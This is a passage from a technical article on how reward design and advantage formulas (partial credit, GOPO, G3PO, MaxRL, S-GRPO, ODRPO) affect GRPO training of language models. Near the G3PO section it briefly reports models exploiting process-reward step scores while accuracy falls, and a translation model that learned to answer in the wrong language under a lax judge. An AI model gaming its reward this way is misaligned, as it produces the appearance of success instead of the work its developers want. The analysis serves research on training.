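The assumption that the outputs are unrelated matters even more, because the conclusion can reverse without it. When the feature vectors of the correct and mediocre outputs have a negative inner product, reinforcing the mediocre output pushes the correct one down, which lengthens the delay and, for some starting points, means the policy never escapes. When the inner product is positive, reinforcing the mediocre output pulls the correct one up, and Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding the mediocre output does no harm for a range of positive values. If the two outputs are similar enough, withholding that reward can keep the policy from ever settling on the correct output.

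Half credit would suit a model that handled the two constraints independently. Suppose the model meets the easy constraint with probability a and the hard one with probability b, each controlled by its own logit. With half credit, the expected reward is (a + b)/2, and the logit for the hard constraint grows at a rate of b(1 − b)/2. With an all-or-nothing reward, the expected reward is ab, and that logit grows at a rate of ab(1 − b). The model therefore learns the hard constraint faster with half credit when a is below 50%, and at least half as fast otherwise. Learning stalls only if learning to meet the easy constraint alone interferes with meeting both.

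### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

Shang and colleagues call the reward that expresses what the developer wants the ground truth, and the reward used in training the proxy. A reward error is a disagreement between the two on one or more outputs. They sort these errors by their effect on how fast the ground-truth reward rises:

- **Harmful** errors slow the rise or reverse it. One kind pays a bad output more than the best output, which is an order inversion. The other pays a bad output a middling reward, above the policy's average but below the best, when the policy produces it more often than the best output. The policy can then stall on it.
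- **Benign** errors make almost no difference. An output whose mistaken reward lies below the policy's initial average usually gains no probability, so the exact value hardly matters. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect.
- **Beneficial** errors speed the rise up. The main example is a low reward for a mediocre output that the policy produces more often than the best one.

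Half credit is an error, and may be a harmful one, if an answer that meets only one constraint is useless to the developer. If the developer values such an answer, the all-or-nothing reward is the error, though it may be beneficial.

A policy can slowly amplify a rare output that gets too much reward. An error on a rare output is therefore provably negligible only when the output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

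To test the classification on language models, Shang and colleagues applied it to reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The usual measure of a reward model is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Their adjusted measure does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure was usually better than the standard one at predicting which reward model would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not consistently help.

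Both measures can be higher for the reward model that gives worse training results. One reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and another ranked 79.6% correctly, but training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the first lowered the ground-truth reward by 1.95, while training it on the second raised the reward by 0.36. The adjusted measure was also higher for the first model, at 85.0% compared with 82.2%.

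### The experiment with pairs of constraints

To test half credit, Shang and colleagues added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts from a public dataset. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 96 rollouts per prompt, and repeated the comparison on two other small models.

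| Model | Constraints | Initial success rates | Half credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Unequal | Easier one only | Both, in about half of runs |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Exactly 13 numbers; each word on a new line | Similar | Both | Both |
| Llama-3.2-3B | At least 5 pronouns; start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | Unequal | Easier one only | Both |
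| Llama-3.2-3B | Start with a verb; at least 5 pronouns | Similar | Both | Both |
| OLMo-2-1B | At least 5 pronouns; make each sentence 5 words longer than the last | Unequal | Easier one only | Both |
| OLMo-2-1B | Quotes nested three deep; no word more than 10 times | Similar | Both | Both |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Every standard punctuation mark; at least 7 names from a list | Unequal | Both | Both |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; count from 10 to 50, printing only certain multiples | Unequal | Both | Neither |

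The first six rows fit the theory. Half credit failed when the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, and worked when the two rates were similar. The last two rows are exceptions that Shang and colleagues report in an appendix. In both, the model learned the two constraints with half credit despite unequal initial success rates, and in the last row it learned neither with the all-or-nothing reward. They conclude that how easily a model learns a constraint depends on more than its initial success rate.

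Part of the difference might come from how similar the answers that meet one constraint are to those that meet both, though the experiment did not measure this. An ordinary paragraph that opens with a verb is little help in producing a text whose words run through the alphabet, so reinforcing such paragraphs may crowd out the rare answers that do both. An answer that uses every punctuation mark, however, needs little change to include seven names.

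Once a model always meets the easy constraint, half credit and the all-or-nothing reward are equivalent under GRPO. Answers earn either 0.5 or 1, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. A fully stalled run therefore contains no sign inversions. Any harm from half credit happened earlier, while the model was learning the easy constraint and the share of answers meeting both constraints was falling or flat.

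With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in the first pair in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU computations are not exactly reproducible. A developer who needs both constraints met would still prefer this reward, since a failed run is easy to recognize and repeat. Half credit reliably teaches the model one constraint, which suits a developer who values partial compliance.

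Shang and colleagues tried several constraint pairs for each model and reported ones they considered representative. The table therefore shows that both outcomes occur, but not how common each is among constraint pairs in general.

### When failures are all there is to learn from

The runs in which Qwen3-1.7B learned neither constraint show the main weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. Because all-fail groups give no signal, learning can't start until the model happens to produce a fully correct answer. The experiment's large groups made that more likely. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 96 contains a correct answer 9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight. A batch of 16 groups of 96 contains one 78% of the time.

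Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Sun and colleagues on models that almost never succeed at first. For those models, starting with partial rewards and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades failures only in groups where every solution fails. A second language model compares each wrong solution to a math problem with a reference solution and finds the first mistake. The reward is the share of steps before that mistake, passed through an S-shaped function. With a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, which appear to be the paper's settings, a solution that goes wrong at the fourth of five steps gets 0.73, and one that goes wrong at the second gets 0.05. Mixed groups keep the 0/1 reward, so a graded failure is never compared with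 a correct answer in the same group. The grading stops after the first 3 of 12 passes through the training data.

SGPO raised the average score on nine math benchmarks for all five models tested:

| Model | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 64.9 to 66.2, depending on the judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.4 | 45.1 |
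| QwQ-32B | 79.2 | 80.2 |

These are the best-tuned results. With two of the judges, the 7B model averaged 64.9 and 64.6 over four runs, about one point above the single GRPO figure. The improvement is clearer on problems that a model rarely solves. Of 209 problems across five benchmarks, the SGPO model solved 180 at least once in 16 attempts, and the GRPO model solved 171. The SGPO model solved ten problems that the GRPO model did not, and missed one that the GRPO model solved. Chen and colleagues caution that the gains vary by benchmark and depend on how informative the failures are, since solutions that go wrong almost immediately give the judge little to grade.

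Chen and colleagues also prove that partial credit speeds up learning in a small model of a two-step problem, the opposite of the Princeton theorem's conclusion. The correct answer takes the right action at both steps, a near miss takes it only at the first, and a complete failure takes it at neither. Reinforcing the near miss or the correct answer helps the other because they share their first step, whereas the outputs in the Princeton theorem share nothing.

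Partial credit has a drawback even in this favorable model. Let p be the probability of a right first step and q the probability of a right second step after it. With groups of two, crediting near misses makes the update to the first step 1/q times as large as under a 0/1 reward, but makes the update to the second step only p times as large. The second update shrinks because of sign inversions. When a near miss is paired with a complete failure, it gets a positive advantage, so GRPO reinforces its wrong second step along with its right first one. The proof covers training that starts at p = q = 0.5, where partial credit doubles the first step's update and halves the second's. From that start, the probability of a fully correct answer stays higher with partial credit at every later training step.

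Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, report larger gains from partial credit that also depends on the order of steps. They had a teacher model split math problems into sub-questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of eight rollouts solve a problem, the model being trained tries it again with the sub-questions, but not their answers, in the prompt. Half of the reward depends on the share of sub-answers that are right before the first error. The model earns the other half only if every sub-answer and the final answer are right. With four sub-questions, a rollout that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, regardless of its later answers. The model therefore can't get credit for an easy later part while skipping a hard earlier one, which it can do when each constraint is worth 0.5 on its own.

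The team trained Qwen3-8B on two datasets and averaged its accuracy over four math and science benchmarks. This first stage raised the average from GRPO's 55.8% to 65.9% on one dataset and from 53.6% to 62.4% on the other. The gain can't be attributed to grading alone, because the sub-questions also guide the model through the problem. On the first dataset, using sub-questions for every problem, including those the model could already solve, gave an average of only 58.5%. This fits the view that partial credit should be limited to problems where full success is rare.

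In the second stage, Liu and colleagues returned to the original problems and gave every wrong answer a reward of zero. Correct answers earned more if a judge found their reasoning useful and concise. This brought the averages to 66.4% and 64.8%. Mixing the two rewards from the start, without a first stage to raise the success rate, reached only 61.0% on the first dataset.

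## Advantages computed from ranks

Partial credit affects training through its exact values, and developers often have little reason to trust them, especially when a learned model assigns the scores. One response is to keep the order of the outputs in a group and discard the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) do this in *GOPO*, short for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. The method sorts the G outputs by reward, gives the best one rank ρ = 1 and the worst one rank ρ = G, and sets

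A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

The best output gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others fall between them in equal steps. In a group of eight, the advantages are always +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including clipping and the KL penalty.

### The case for discarding scores

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, teaching it to give a higher score to the answer a person preferred. Its scores are therefore more reliable for ranking two answers than for measuring how good either one is. Choi and colleagues argue that GRPO relies on the less reliable information, because its advantages depend on the distances between scores.

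A single bad score can distort GRPO's advantages more than GOPO's. Suppose a reward model gives seven outputs scores of 1 to 7 and mistakenly gives the eighth a 50. The mean is 9.75, so GRPO penalizes the other seven outputs, with advantages between −0.57 and −0.18. GOPO also reinforces the outlier, with an advantage of +2, but it gives positive advantages to the outputs that scored 7, 6 and 5 too.

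Choi and colleagues proposed GOPO for tasks that have no pass/fail criterion. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following, with groups of eight. For the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. It judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority of the five decided the winner. Averaged over the published checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, GOPO's win rates were:

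| Model | Summarization | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

Individual checkpoints ranged from 46% to 62%. GOPO also reached GRPO's final validation reward in about half the steps. On summarization, for example, the 8B model reached it at step 100. Answers from these early checkpoints won 50% to 53% of comparisons with GRPO's final model.

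GOPO improves quality slightly, and part of its speedup may come from larger updates. Its mean squared advantage is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for groups of eight, compared with 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that this makes gradients larger and report that GOPO's models drift from the reference model faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the speedup comes from the ranks themselves.

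The distances between scores can also be informative, which is why *HumorGen* (2026), a method for training models to write jokes, initially kept them. A few jokes in its data score far above the rest, so the median advantage after division by σ is −0.48. Evenly spaced ranks move the median to 0 but no longer show how far ahead the best jokes are.

### What the formula implies when answers can be wrong

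Choi and colleagues report no results for tasks in which every output is either correct or incorrect. What GOPO would do there can be derived from the formula. If all eight scores in a group differ, GOPO reinforces four outputs and penalizes four, whatever their quality. Even if the reward ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, the signs match correctness only when exactly four outputs are correct:

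| Correct outputs | Failures reinforced | Correct outputs penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |

When every answer in a group fails, GOPO still gives the highest-scoring one an advantage of +2, the largest it can give, and when every answer is correct, it still gives the lowest-scoring one −2.

Subtracting the group mean protects better against rewarding failures than using ranks does, because it penalizes every failure once the pass rate reaches the largest partial credit. Suppose three of eight outputs are correct and no failure earns more than 0.1. The mean reward is then at least 0.375, so GRPO penalizes all five failures, while GOPO still gives the best of them an advantage of +0.29.

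Ranks can also make a correct answer rarer. If tied outputs share their average rank, an output's expected GOPO advantage is twice the difference between two probabilities: that another sample scores lower, and that another sample scores higher. Take a policy with three possible outputs, each with its own softmax score, as in the earlier examples:

| Output | Reward | Probability | Growth rate of score, group mean | Growth rate of score, ranks |
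|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.02 | +0.019 | +0.039 |
| Nearly worthless | 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.012 | +0.364 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.28 | −0.008 | −0.403 |

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by σ raises only the correct output's score. Using ranks instead raises the nearly worthless output's score nine times as fast as the correct one's. The correct output becomes less likely at first because its score grows at a rate of 0.039, below the probability-weighted average of 0.143. Lowering the nearly worthless output's reward further wouldn't prevent this, since any value above 0 produces the same ranks.

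### Ties

With a 0/1 reward, every group of three or more outputs contains ties. Choi and colleagues define ranks as if each output had a different one and do not discuss ties, which are rare when a reward model produces decimal scores. Code that only sorts the rewards would break ties arbitrarily.

If the trainer breaks ties arbitrarily in a group with six correct outputs and two wrong ones, two of the correct outputs get advantages of −0.29 and −0.86, although they earned the same reward as the output that gets +2. If tied outputs share their average rank, the correct ones all have rank 3.5 and get +0.57, while the wrong ones have rank 7.5 and get −1.71.

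Average ranks restore the guarantees of a pass/fail reward. If k of the G outputs in a group are correct, the formula gives each correct output an advantage of 2(G − k)/(G − 1) and each incorrect one −2k/(G − 1). These are 2G/(G − 1) times the advantages from Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits division by σ. For groups of eight, that factor is about 2.29. If all outputs fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero.

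Arbitrary tie-breaking gives the same advantages on average, so it adds noise but no bias if the order of tied outputs is unrelated to their content. In an all-fail group, however, the entire update is noise, because eight outputs with identical rewards get advantages from +2 to −2. Bias would appear if, for example, the trainer listed rollouts in the order they finished and sorting kept that order among ties. Shorter answers would then tend to get higher advantages.

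### Ranking by correctness first

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) applies GOPO to tasks that have right answers, using scores from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong answer has the highest step score in a group of six, so GOPO gives it an advantage of +2. Ranking preserves this order inversion in the reward.

Their own method, G3PO, ranks outputs by correctness first and uses the step score only to order outputs with the same correctness. Outputs that tie on both share their average rank. In the same example, the wrong answer drops to fourth place, behind the three correct ones, and gets −0.4. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with all three methods and measured average accuracy:

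| Task | GRPO, correctness only | GOPO, step scores only | G3PO, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 37.4% | 37.1% | 42.1% |
| Judging bias in clinical trials | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| Medical questions | 62.7% | No usable answers | 65.2% |

G3PO guarantees the order of the advantages but not their signs. In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones with different step scores, three wrong answers get positive advantages of +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29. Pronesti and colleagues note that when every output in a group fails, G3PO has only the step scores to rank them by, as in GOPO. G3PO still beat GRPO with a 0/1 reward, which never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage. The information in the step scores may have helped more than the positive advantages for wrong answers hurt.

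GRPO with a reward of 0.8 for correctness plus 0.2 times the step score averaged 39.5% on math, 2.6 points below G3PO. Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's gain to the strict priority it gives correctness, but this GRPO reward gives correctness the same priority. Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so the sum puts every correct answer above every wrong one and otherwise orders them by step score, exactly as G3PO does. The difference must therefore come from how the two methods space the advantages, or from chance, since the math results come from a single seed.

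Putting correctness first may also limit the damage when a model learns to exploit the step scores. In a longer run on math, GRPO with the two rewards added together lost 1.6 points of accuracy while its average step score rose from 0.65 to 0.91. G3PO lost 0.5 points while its step score rose from 0.64 to 0.77. However, the strict order makes checker errors harmful, because it ranks a correct answer that the checker rejects below every answer the checker accepts.

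### Dividing by the standard deviation also discards magnitude

GRPO itself discards the scale of the scores. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number also multiplies σ by that number, so the advantages don't change. A failed answer with 0.02 credit, in a group where the other seven get 0, therefore has the same advantage as a lone correct answer, +2.65. Without the division by σ, its advantage would be +0.0175.

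Dividing by σ preserves the relative gaps between rewards within a group, while ranking erases them. Rewards of 0, 0.02 and 1 become −0.73, −0.69 and +1.41 under GRPO, but −2, 0 and +2 under GOPO. When the gaps are equal, both methods lose the size of the gaps. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In that paper, rewards rose faster and peaked higher when a constant factor of 6 replaced the division by σ.

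The harm from dividing by σ depends on how noisy the rewards are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. If the outputs in a group are about equally good, most of σ comes from noise, and dividing by σ turns that noise into advantages of ordinary size. In its experiments, removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, after the division, the minimum error of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. If σ falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and nothing else changes, that minimum rises a hundredfold.

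Dividing by each group's standard deviation, σ, can also help. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* trains its recommender with a 0/1 reward but also tests a variant that scores each suggestion by the share of people who named it. With that variant, dividing by σ gave a recall of 22.5%, compared with 22.0% when dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch.

In the three-output example above, GRPO would lose much of its protection if it divided by σ. About 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in most of these, dividing by σ would give failures with a reward of 0.01 sizeable positive advantages.

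GOPO amplifies small differences by design, because Choi and colleagues want it to act on differences that are "small but reliable". But if eight outputs are equally good and the reward model's noise determines their order, GOPO still assigns them advantages ranging from +2 to −2. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often reward models rank similar outputs correctly.

### How often judges rank outputs correctly

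In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately judges rank machine translations. They point out that a judge that ranks a worse translation above a better one steers GRPO in the wrong direction. They compared judges that score each translation separately with judges that see the whole group at once, using the share of pairs each judge orders correctly. A tie counts as correct only if the reference ratings are also tied. On the hard set, which contains idioms, slang and specialist terms, the judge must prefer an expert's translation to a weaker model's.

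| Judge | Average, separate | Average, joint | Hard set, separate | Hard set, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 70% | 51% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 68% | 47% | 82% |
| Trained 7B judge | 49% | 64% | 38% | 74% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 40% | 45% | 45% |

One reason for the gap is that separate scoring gives many translations the maximum score, and GRPO learns nothing from translations with equal scores. Depending on the test set, Gemini gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations when it scored them separately, and to between 22% and 40% when it compared them.

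These results partly support the case for ranks, since judges do better when they compare outputs. But they don't show that an ordinary reward model ranks outputs reliably. Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model on pairs of translations, the kind of training Choi and colleagues' argument relies on. It ordered 62% of pairs correctly on average and 59% on the hard set. When such a model reverses two neighboring outputs in a group of eight, the advantage GOPO assigns to each is off by 0.57, no matter how close their scores were.

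The team then trained a 7B translation model with each reward, and another language model graded the results out of 100:

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Separate scores, trained 7B judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
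| Joint scores (GRRM) | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The judge that scored each translation on its own didn't penalize answers in the wrong language, so the translation model learned to reply in English even when the target was another language. Converting the scores to ranks couldn't have fixed this if the English replies outscored real translations.

Yang and colleagues caution that when translations are judged jointly, the best of several bad ones may still get a high score. GOPO likewise gives a high score to the best response in a group where every response fails.

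### When the reward depends on the group

Under joint judging, an output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group. This violates an assumption of the proof that subtracting the group mean leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens as a result.

An output can now affect training through its own reward and through its effect on the other outputs' rewards. To maximize the group's average reward, an update must give both a weight of 1. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO without division by σ gives the effect on others a weight of −1/(G − 1) relative to the output's own reward, or −1/7 in groups of eight, so GRPO favors outputs that lower the rewards of the rest of the group.

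This can defeat the purpose of a reward. Gao and colleagues trained a 9B model to match the distribution of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions, using a reward that penalized repeated answers within a group. With groups of two, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator with the correct weight lowered it to 0.08.

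They also prove that for some rewards based on pairwise comparisons, GRPO's update is not the gradient of any objective. This happens in groups of more than two outputs when one output's gain in a comparison is partly another's loss.

The paper does not discuss GOPO or rank transforms by name, but it does cover rewards equal to an output's win rate within its group, and ranks are a linear function of win rates. An output's GOPO advantage is the share of the other outputs it beats minus the share that beat it, multiplied by two. When one output beats another, its advantage therefore rises by as much as the other's falls. Applying Gao and colleagues' criterion to this formula shows that GOPO's expected update is not the gradient of any objective if the policy can produce outputs with three or more different scores. Each output is compared with others from the current policy, which changes during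 training, and a policy's average win rate against itself is always 50%.

Gao and colleagues call win rates "harmless alone" because, when they are used alone, subtracting the group mean only enlarges the update by a factor of G/(G − 1). GOPO also avoids cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because a single reward model can't produce them. The top-scoring output always has a positive expected advantage. But average reward can fall during training, as it does at first in the three-output example, where the model replaces correct answers with failures that score 0.01.

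## Formulas that require a reward of exactly 0 or 1

With a 0/1 reward, a group's mean reward is also its pass rate. Several advantage formulas rely on this, and a trainer will usually run them on partial-credit rewards without raising an error. The effects range from a harmless rescaling to advantages with the wrong sign for every rollout in the group.

### A fixed advantage for every correct answer

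The fixed baseline that Nie and colleagues tested amounts to an advantage of A = 2r − 1, which is +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every incorrect one. It lets the model learn from groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, which made up 69% of the groups in one of their GRPO runs. The figure would have been 32% if every problem had the same 25% success rate. It was higher because success rates clustered at the extremes. At the start of a related run, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

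Another formula gives each answer in an all-fail group an advantage of −1/4 instead of −1. On grade-school math with groups of four, it reached 45.9%, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 73.8% for the fixed advantage. Its average gradient was smaller than GRPO's, which supports the view that the gain over GRPO came from learning from unanimous groups. On the harder MATH-500 problems, with groups of eight, the fixed advantage averaged 29.3% over three seeds, below GRPO's 32.3%.

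Since 2r − 1 equals 2(r − 0.5), the formula has an implicit correctness threshold of 0.5. With a 0/1 reward, any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate right from wrong. With graded rewards, a failure given 0.6 credit gets an advantage of +0.2, while a correct answer marked down to 0.45 gets −0.1. The code verifier's rewards fit the formula even less well. A narrowly correct verdict, worth 0.5, gets an advantage of zero, and failures worth −1 and −2 get −3 and −5.

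GRPO penalizes a failed answer when its partial credit is below the group mean, but the fixed formula gives it the same advantage however well the rest of the group does. If seven of eight answers are correct and the eighth fails with a credit of 0.6, the group mean is 0.95, so the failure gets a negative advantage under GRPO. The fixed formula still gives it +0.2.

Partial credit also undermines the proof that all-fail groups raise the success rate, because the proof gives every failure the same negative advantage. If every failure earns 0.6, an all-fail group reinforces all of its answers, and the average update from such groups lowers the success rate. At a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, about two thirds of groups are all-fail. The average update over all groups still favors correct answers, which get +1, but only because the updates from the remaining third outweigh the rest.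 Subtracting a threshold, as in the static variant of CoRPO, avoids the problem if the threshold is higher than every failure's credit.

### A shortcut for the standard deviation

A group's variance is the mean of its squared rewards minus the square of its mean reward. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean of squared 0/1 rewards is simply μ, and the standard deviation becomes

σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

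*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives this form for 0/1 rewards by summing over successes and failures. When a reward r is strictly between 0 and 1, r² is smaller than r, so the shortcut μ(1 − μ), where μ is the group's mean reward, overstates the variance. The excess equals the group's average of r(1 − r).

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, use the shortcut in a method called S-GRPO. Their concern is that a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. If the only success in a group of eight is a lucky guess, the group should have produced no update, but GRPO gives the guess +2.65. They assume that each reward is wrong with a fixed probability q and estimate the true pass rate as

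t = (μ − q)/(1 − 2q)

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. S-GRPO then multiplies the group's GRPO advantages by

w = (1 − 2q) √(t(1 − t)) / √(μ(1 − μ))

With q = 0.1, a group of eight with four successes has a weight of 0.8, and a group with one success has a weight of 0.42. With q = 0.15, the group with one success has a weight of zero.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for GRPO and 47.3% for Dr. GRPO. Each figure is the average of a run's three best checkpoints, so it measures peak rather than final accuracy. When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning.

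When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the mean reward. If rewards can fall between 0 and 1, using this formula as the denominator can make the advantages too small, but it doesn't change their signs. For rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the true standard deviation is 0.041 but the formula gives 0.5, which shrinks the outer advantages from ±1.22 to ±0.1. This error can help by keeping a small difference in reward from producing a large advantage. If seven failures earn 0 and the eighth earns 0.02, correct normalization gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, but the formula gives it +0.35.

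Partial credit distorts the noise weight more. Suppose all eight answers fail with an average credit of 0.3, and q is 0.1. The formula estimates a true pass rate of 25% and assigns the group a weight of 0.76, more than a group with one success in eight would get under a 0/1 reward. S-GRPO was meant to discount groups whose few successes might be errors, but with partial credit it treats a group with no successes as if it had several.

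The formula fails when the group mean is negative or above 1, because μ(1 − μ) is then negative and has no real square root. At the code verifier's group mean of −1.125, for example, μ(1 − μ) is −2.39. Common numerical libraries return "not a number" for the square root, which is easy to notice but can spread through the gradient to every parameter.

Dividing by σ preserves the direction of the average update on a single prompt when rewards are 0 or 1, but it can change the direction for other rewards, even if σ is the true standard deviation. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs and groups of two. In a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose three equally likely outputs are worth 1, 0.1 and 0. Without the division, the score of the 0.1 output falls almost three quarters as fast as the score of the 0 output.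 With the division, it doesn't change on average, because the 0.1 output is paired with the better output as often as with the worse one, and those updates cancel.

### Dividing by the mean reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward maximizes the success rate p. MaxRL, which Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, aims at log p, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which is also the average of ∇log π over correct outputs. MaxRL estimates it by averaging over the successes in a group and subtracting the average over all rollouts. This amounts to an advantage of

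A = (r − μ)/μ

In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of +3 and each wrong answer gets −1. If only one answer is correct, it gets +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO.

A finite group cannot recover log p exactly, since a group without successes gives no information about p's relative size. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging over the successes among N rollouts follows the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Larger groups therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with MaxRL and with GRPO, then sampled 4,096 answers to each of 30 competition problems. The MaxRL model solved 27 problems at least once, while the GRPO model and the untrained model each solved 23.

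The published algorithm makes no update unless the group mean is above zero. With a 0/1 reward, this condition means that the group contains a success. *RL2ML* (2026) states the condition in terms of successes and sets the estimator to zero when there are none. With partial credit, the mean can be above zero even when every answer fails. If seven failures earn 0 and an eighth earns 0.02, the eighth gets an advantage of +7, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get.

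Tajwar and colleagues say that MaxRL does not extend directly to arbitrary rewards. In an appendix, they apply the same formula to non-negative rewards with a positive mean, which makes the objective the logarithm of the expected reward. This version beat GRPO on mazes where shorter paths earned more. Because the mean is positive, each rollout's advantage has the same sign as under GRPO, so a failed rollout that scores above the mean still gets a positive advantage.

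If the mean is negative and the code lacks the check, every sign reverses. Take the code verifier's group with seven verdicts at −1 and one at −2, whose mean is −1.125:

- a verdict at −1 gets 0.125/(−1.125) = −0.11
- the verdict at −2 gets −0.875/(−1.125) = +0.78

The trainer reinforces the most confident mistake and suppresses the milder ones. The result is worse for the group with the same mean whose rewards are 1 for one verdict, −1 for four and −2 for three. Its only correct verdict gets an advantage of −1.89, the strongest penalty in the group, while each of the three confident mistakes gets +0.78.

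The check prevents this reversal by discarding the whole group, including the rare correct verdict. It doesn't help when the mean is slightly above zero. For example, four verdicts at 1, one at 0.5, two at −1 and one at −2 average 0.0625, and the advantages range from +15 to −33.

Adding 2 to every verifier reward would make them all non-negative. This would not change GRPO's advantages, but it would change MaxRL's, because MaxRL divides by the mean reward. In the group with seven mild failures and one severe one, the rewards would become 1 for each mild failure and 0 for the severe one, with a mean of 0.875. The advantages would be +0.14 and −1, respectively. The mild failures would again rank above the severe one, but they would also have a positive advantage again.

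### Splitting a score into yes/no thresholds

Another approach turns the graded score into several 0/1 rewards, for which the formulas are valid. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) does this for integer scores from a language model judge. For each level k, it gives an answer a reward of 1 if the answer scored at least k and 0 otherwise, then computes an advantage from these rewards. It then adds up the advantages across levels.

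Suppose four answers score 4, 3, 1 and 1, and only a 4 counts as correct. Every answer scores at least 1, so that level contributes nothing. With division by σ at each of the other levels, the advantages are:

| Score | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | +1 | +1 | +1.73 | +3.73 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −0.58 | +1.42 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 | −2.58 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 | −2.58 |

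The failure that scored 3 gets a positive advantage. Each column has the right signs for what it measures, but only the last column measures correctness, and the other two outweigh it.

This outcome is certain in an all-fail group if the scores differ. The correctness level contributes nothing, and the best failed answer passes every level that any answer passes. The only weighting that prevents this gives all the weight to the correctness level, which brings back the binary reward.

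Patel and colleagues also give a version for continuous rewards, which multiplies the advantage at each threshold by the gap between neighboring rewards. The following table applies it, along with the earlier formulas, to the group with two correct answers, one failure at 0.6 and five at 0:

| Formula | Correct | Failure at 0.6 | Failure at 0 |
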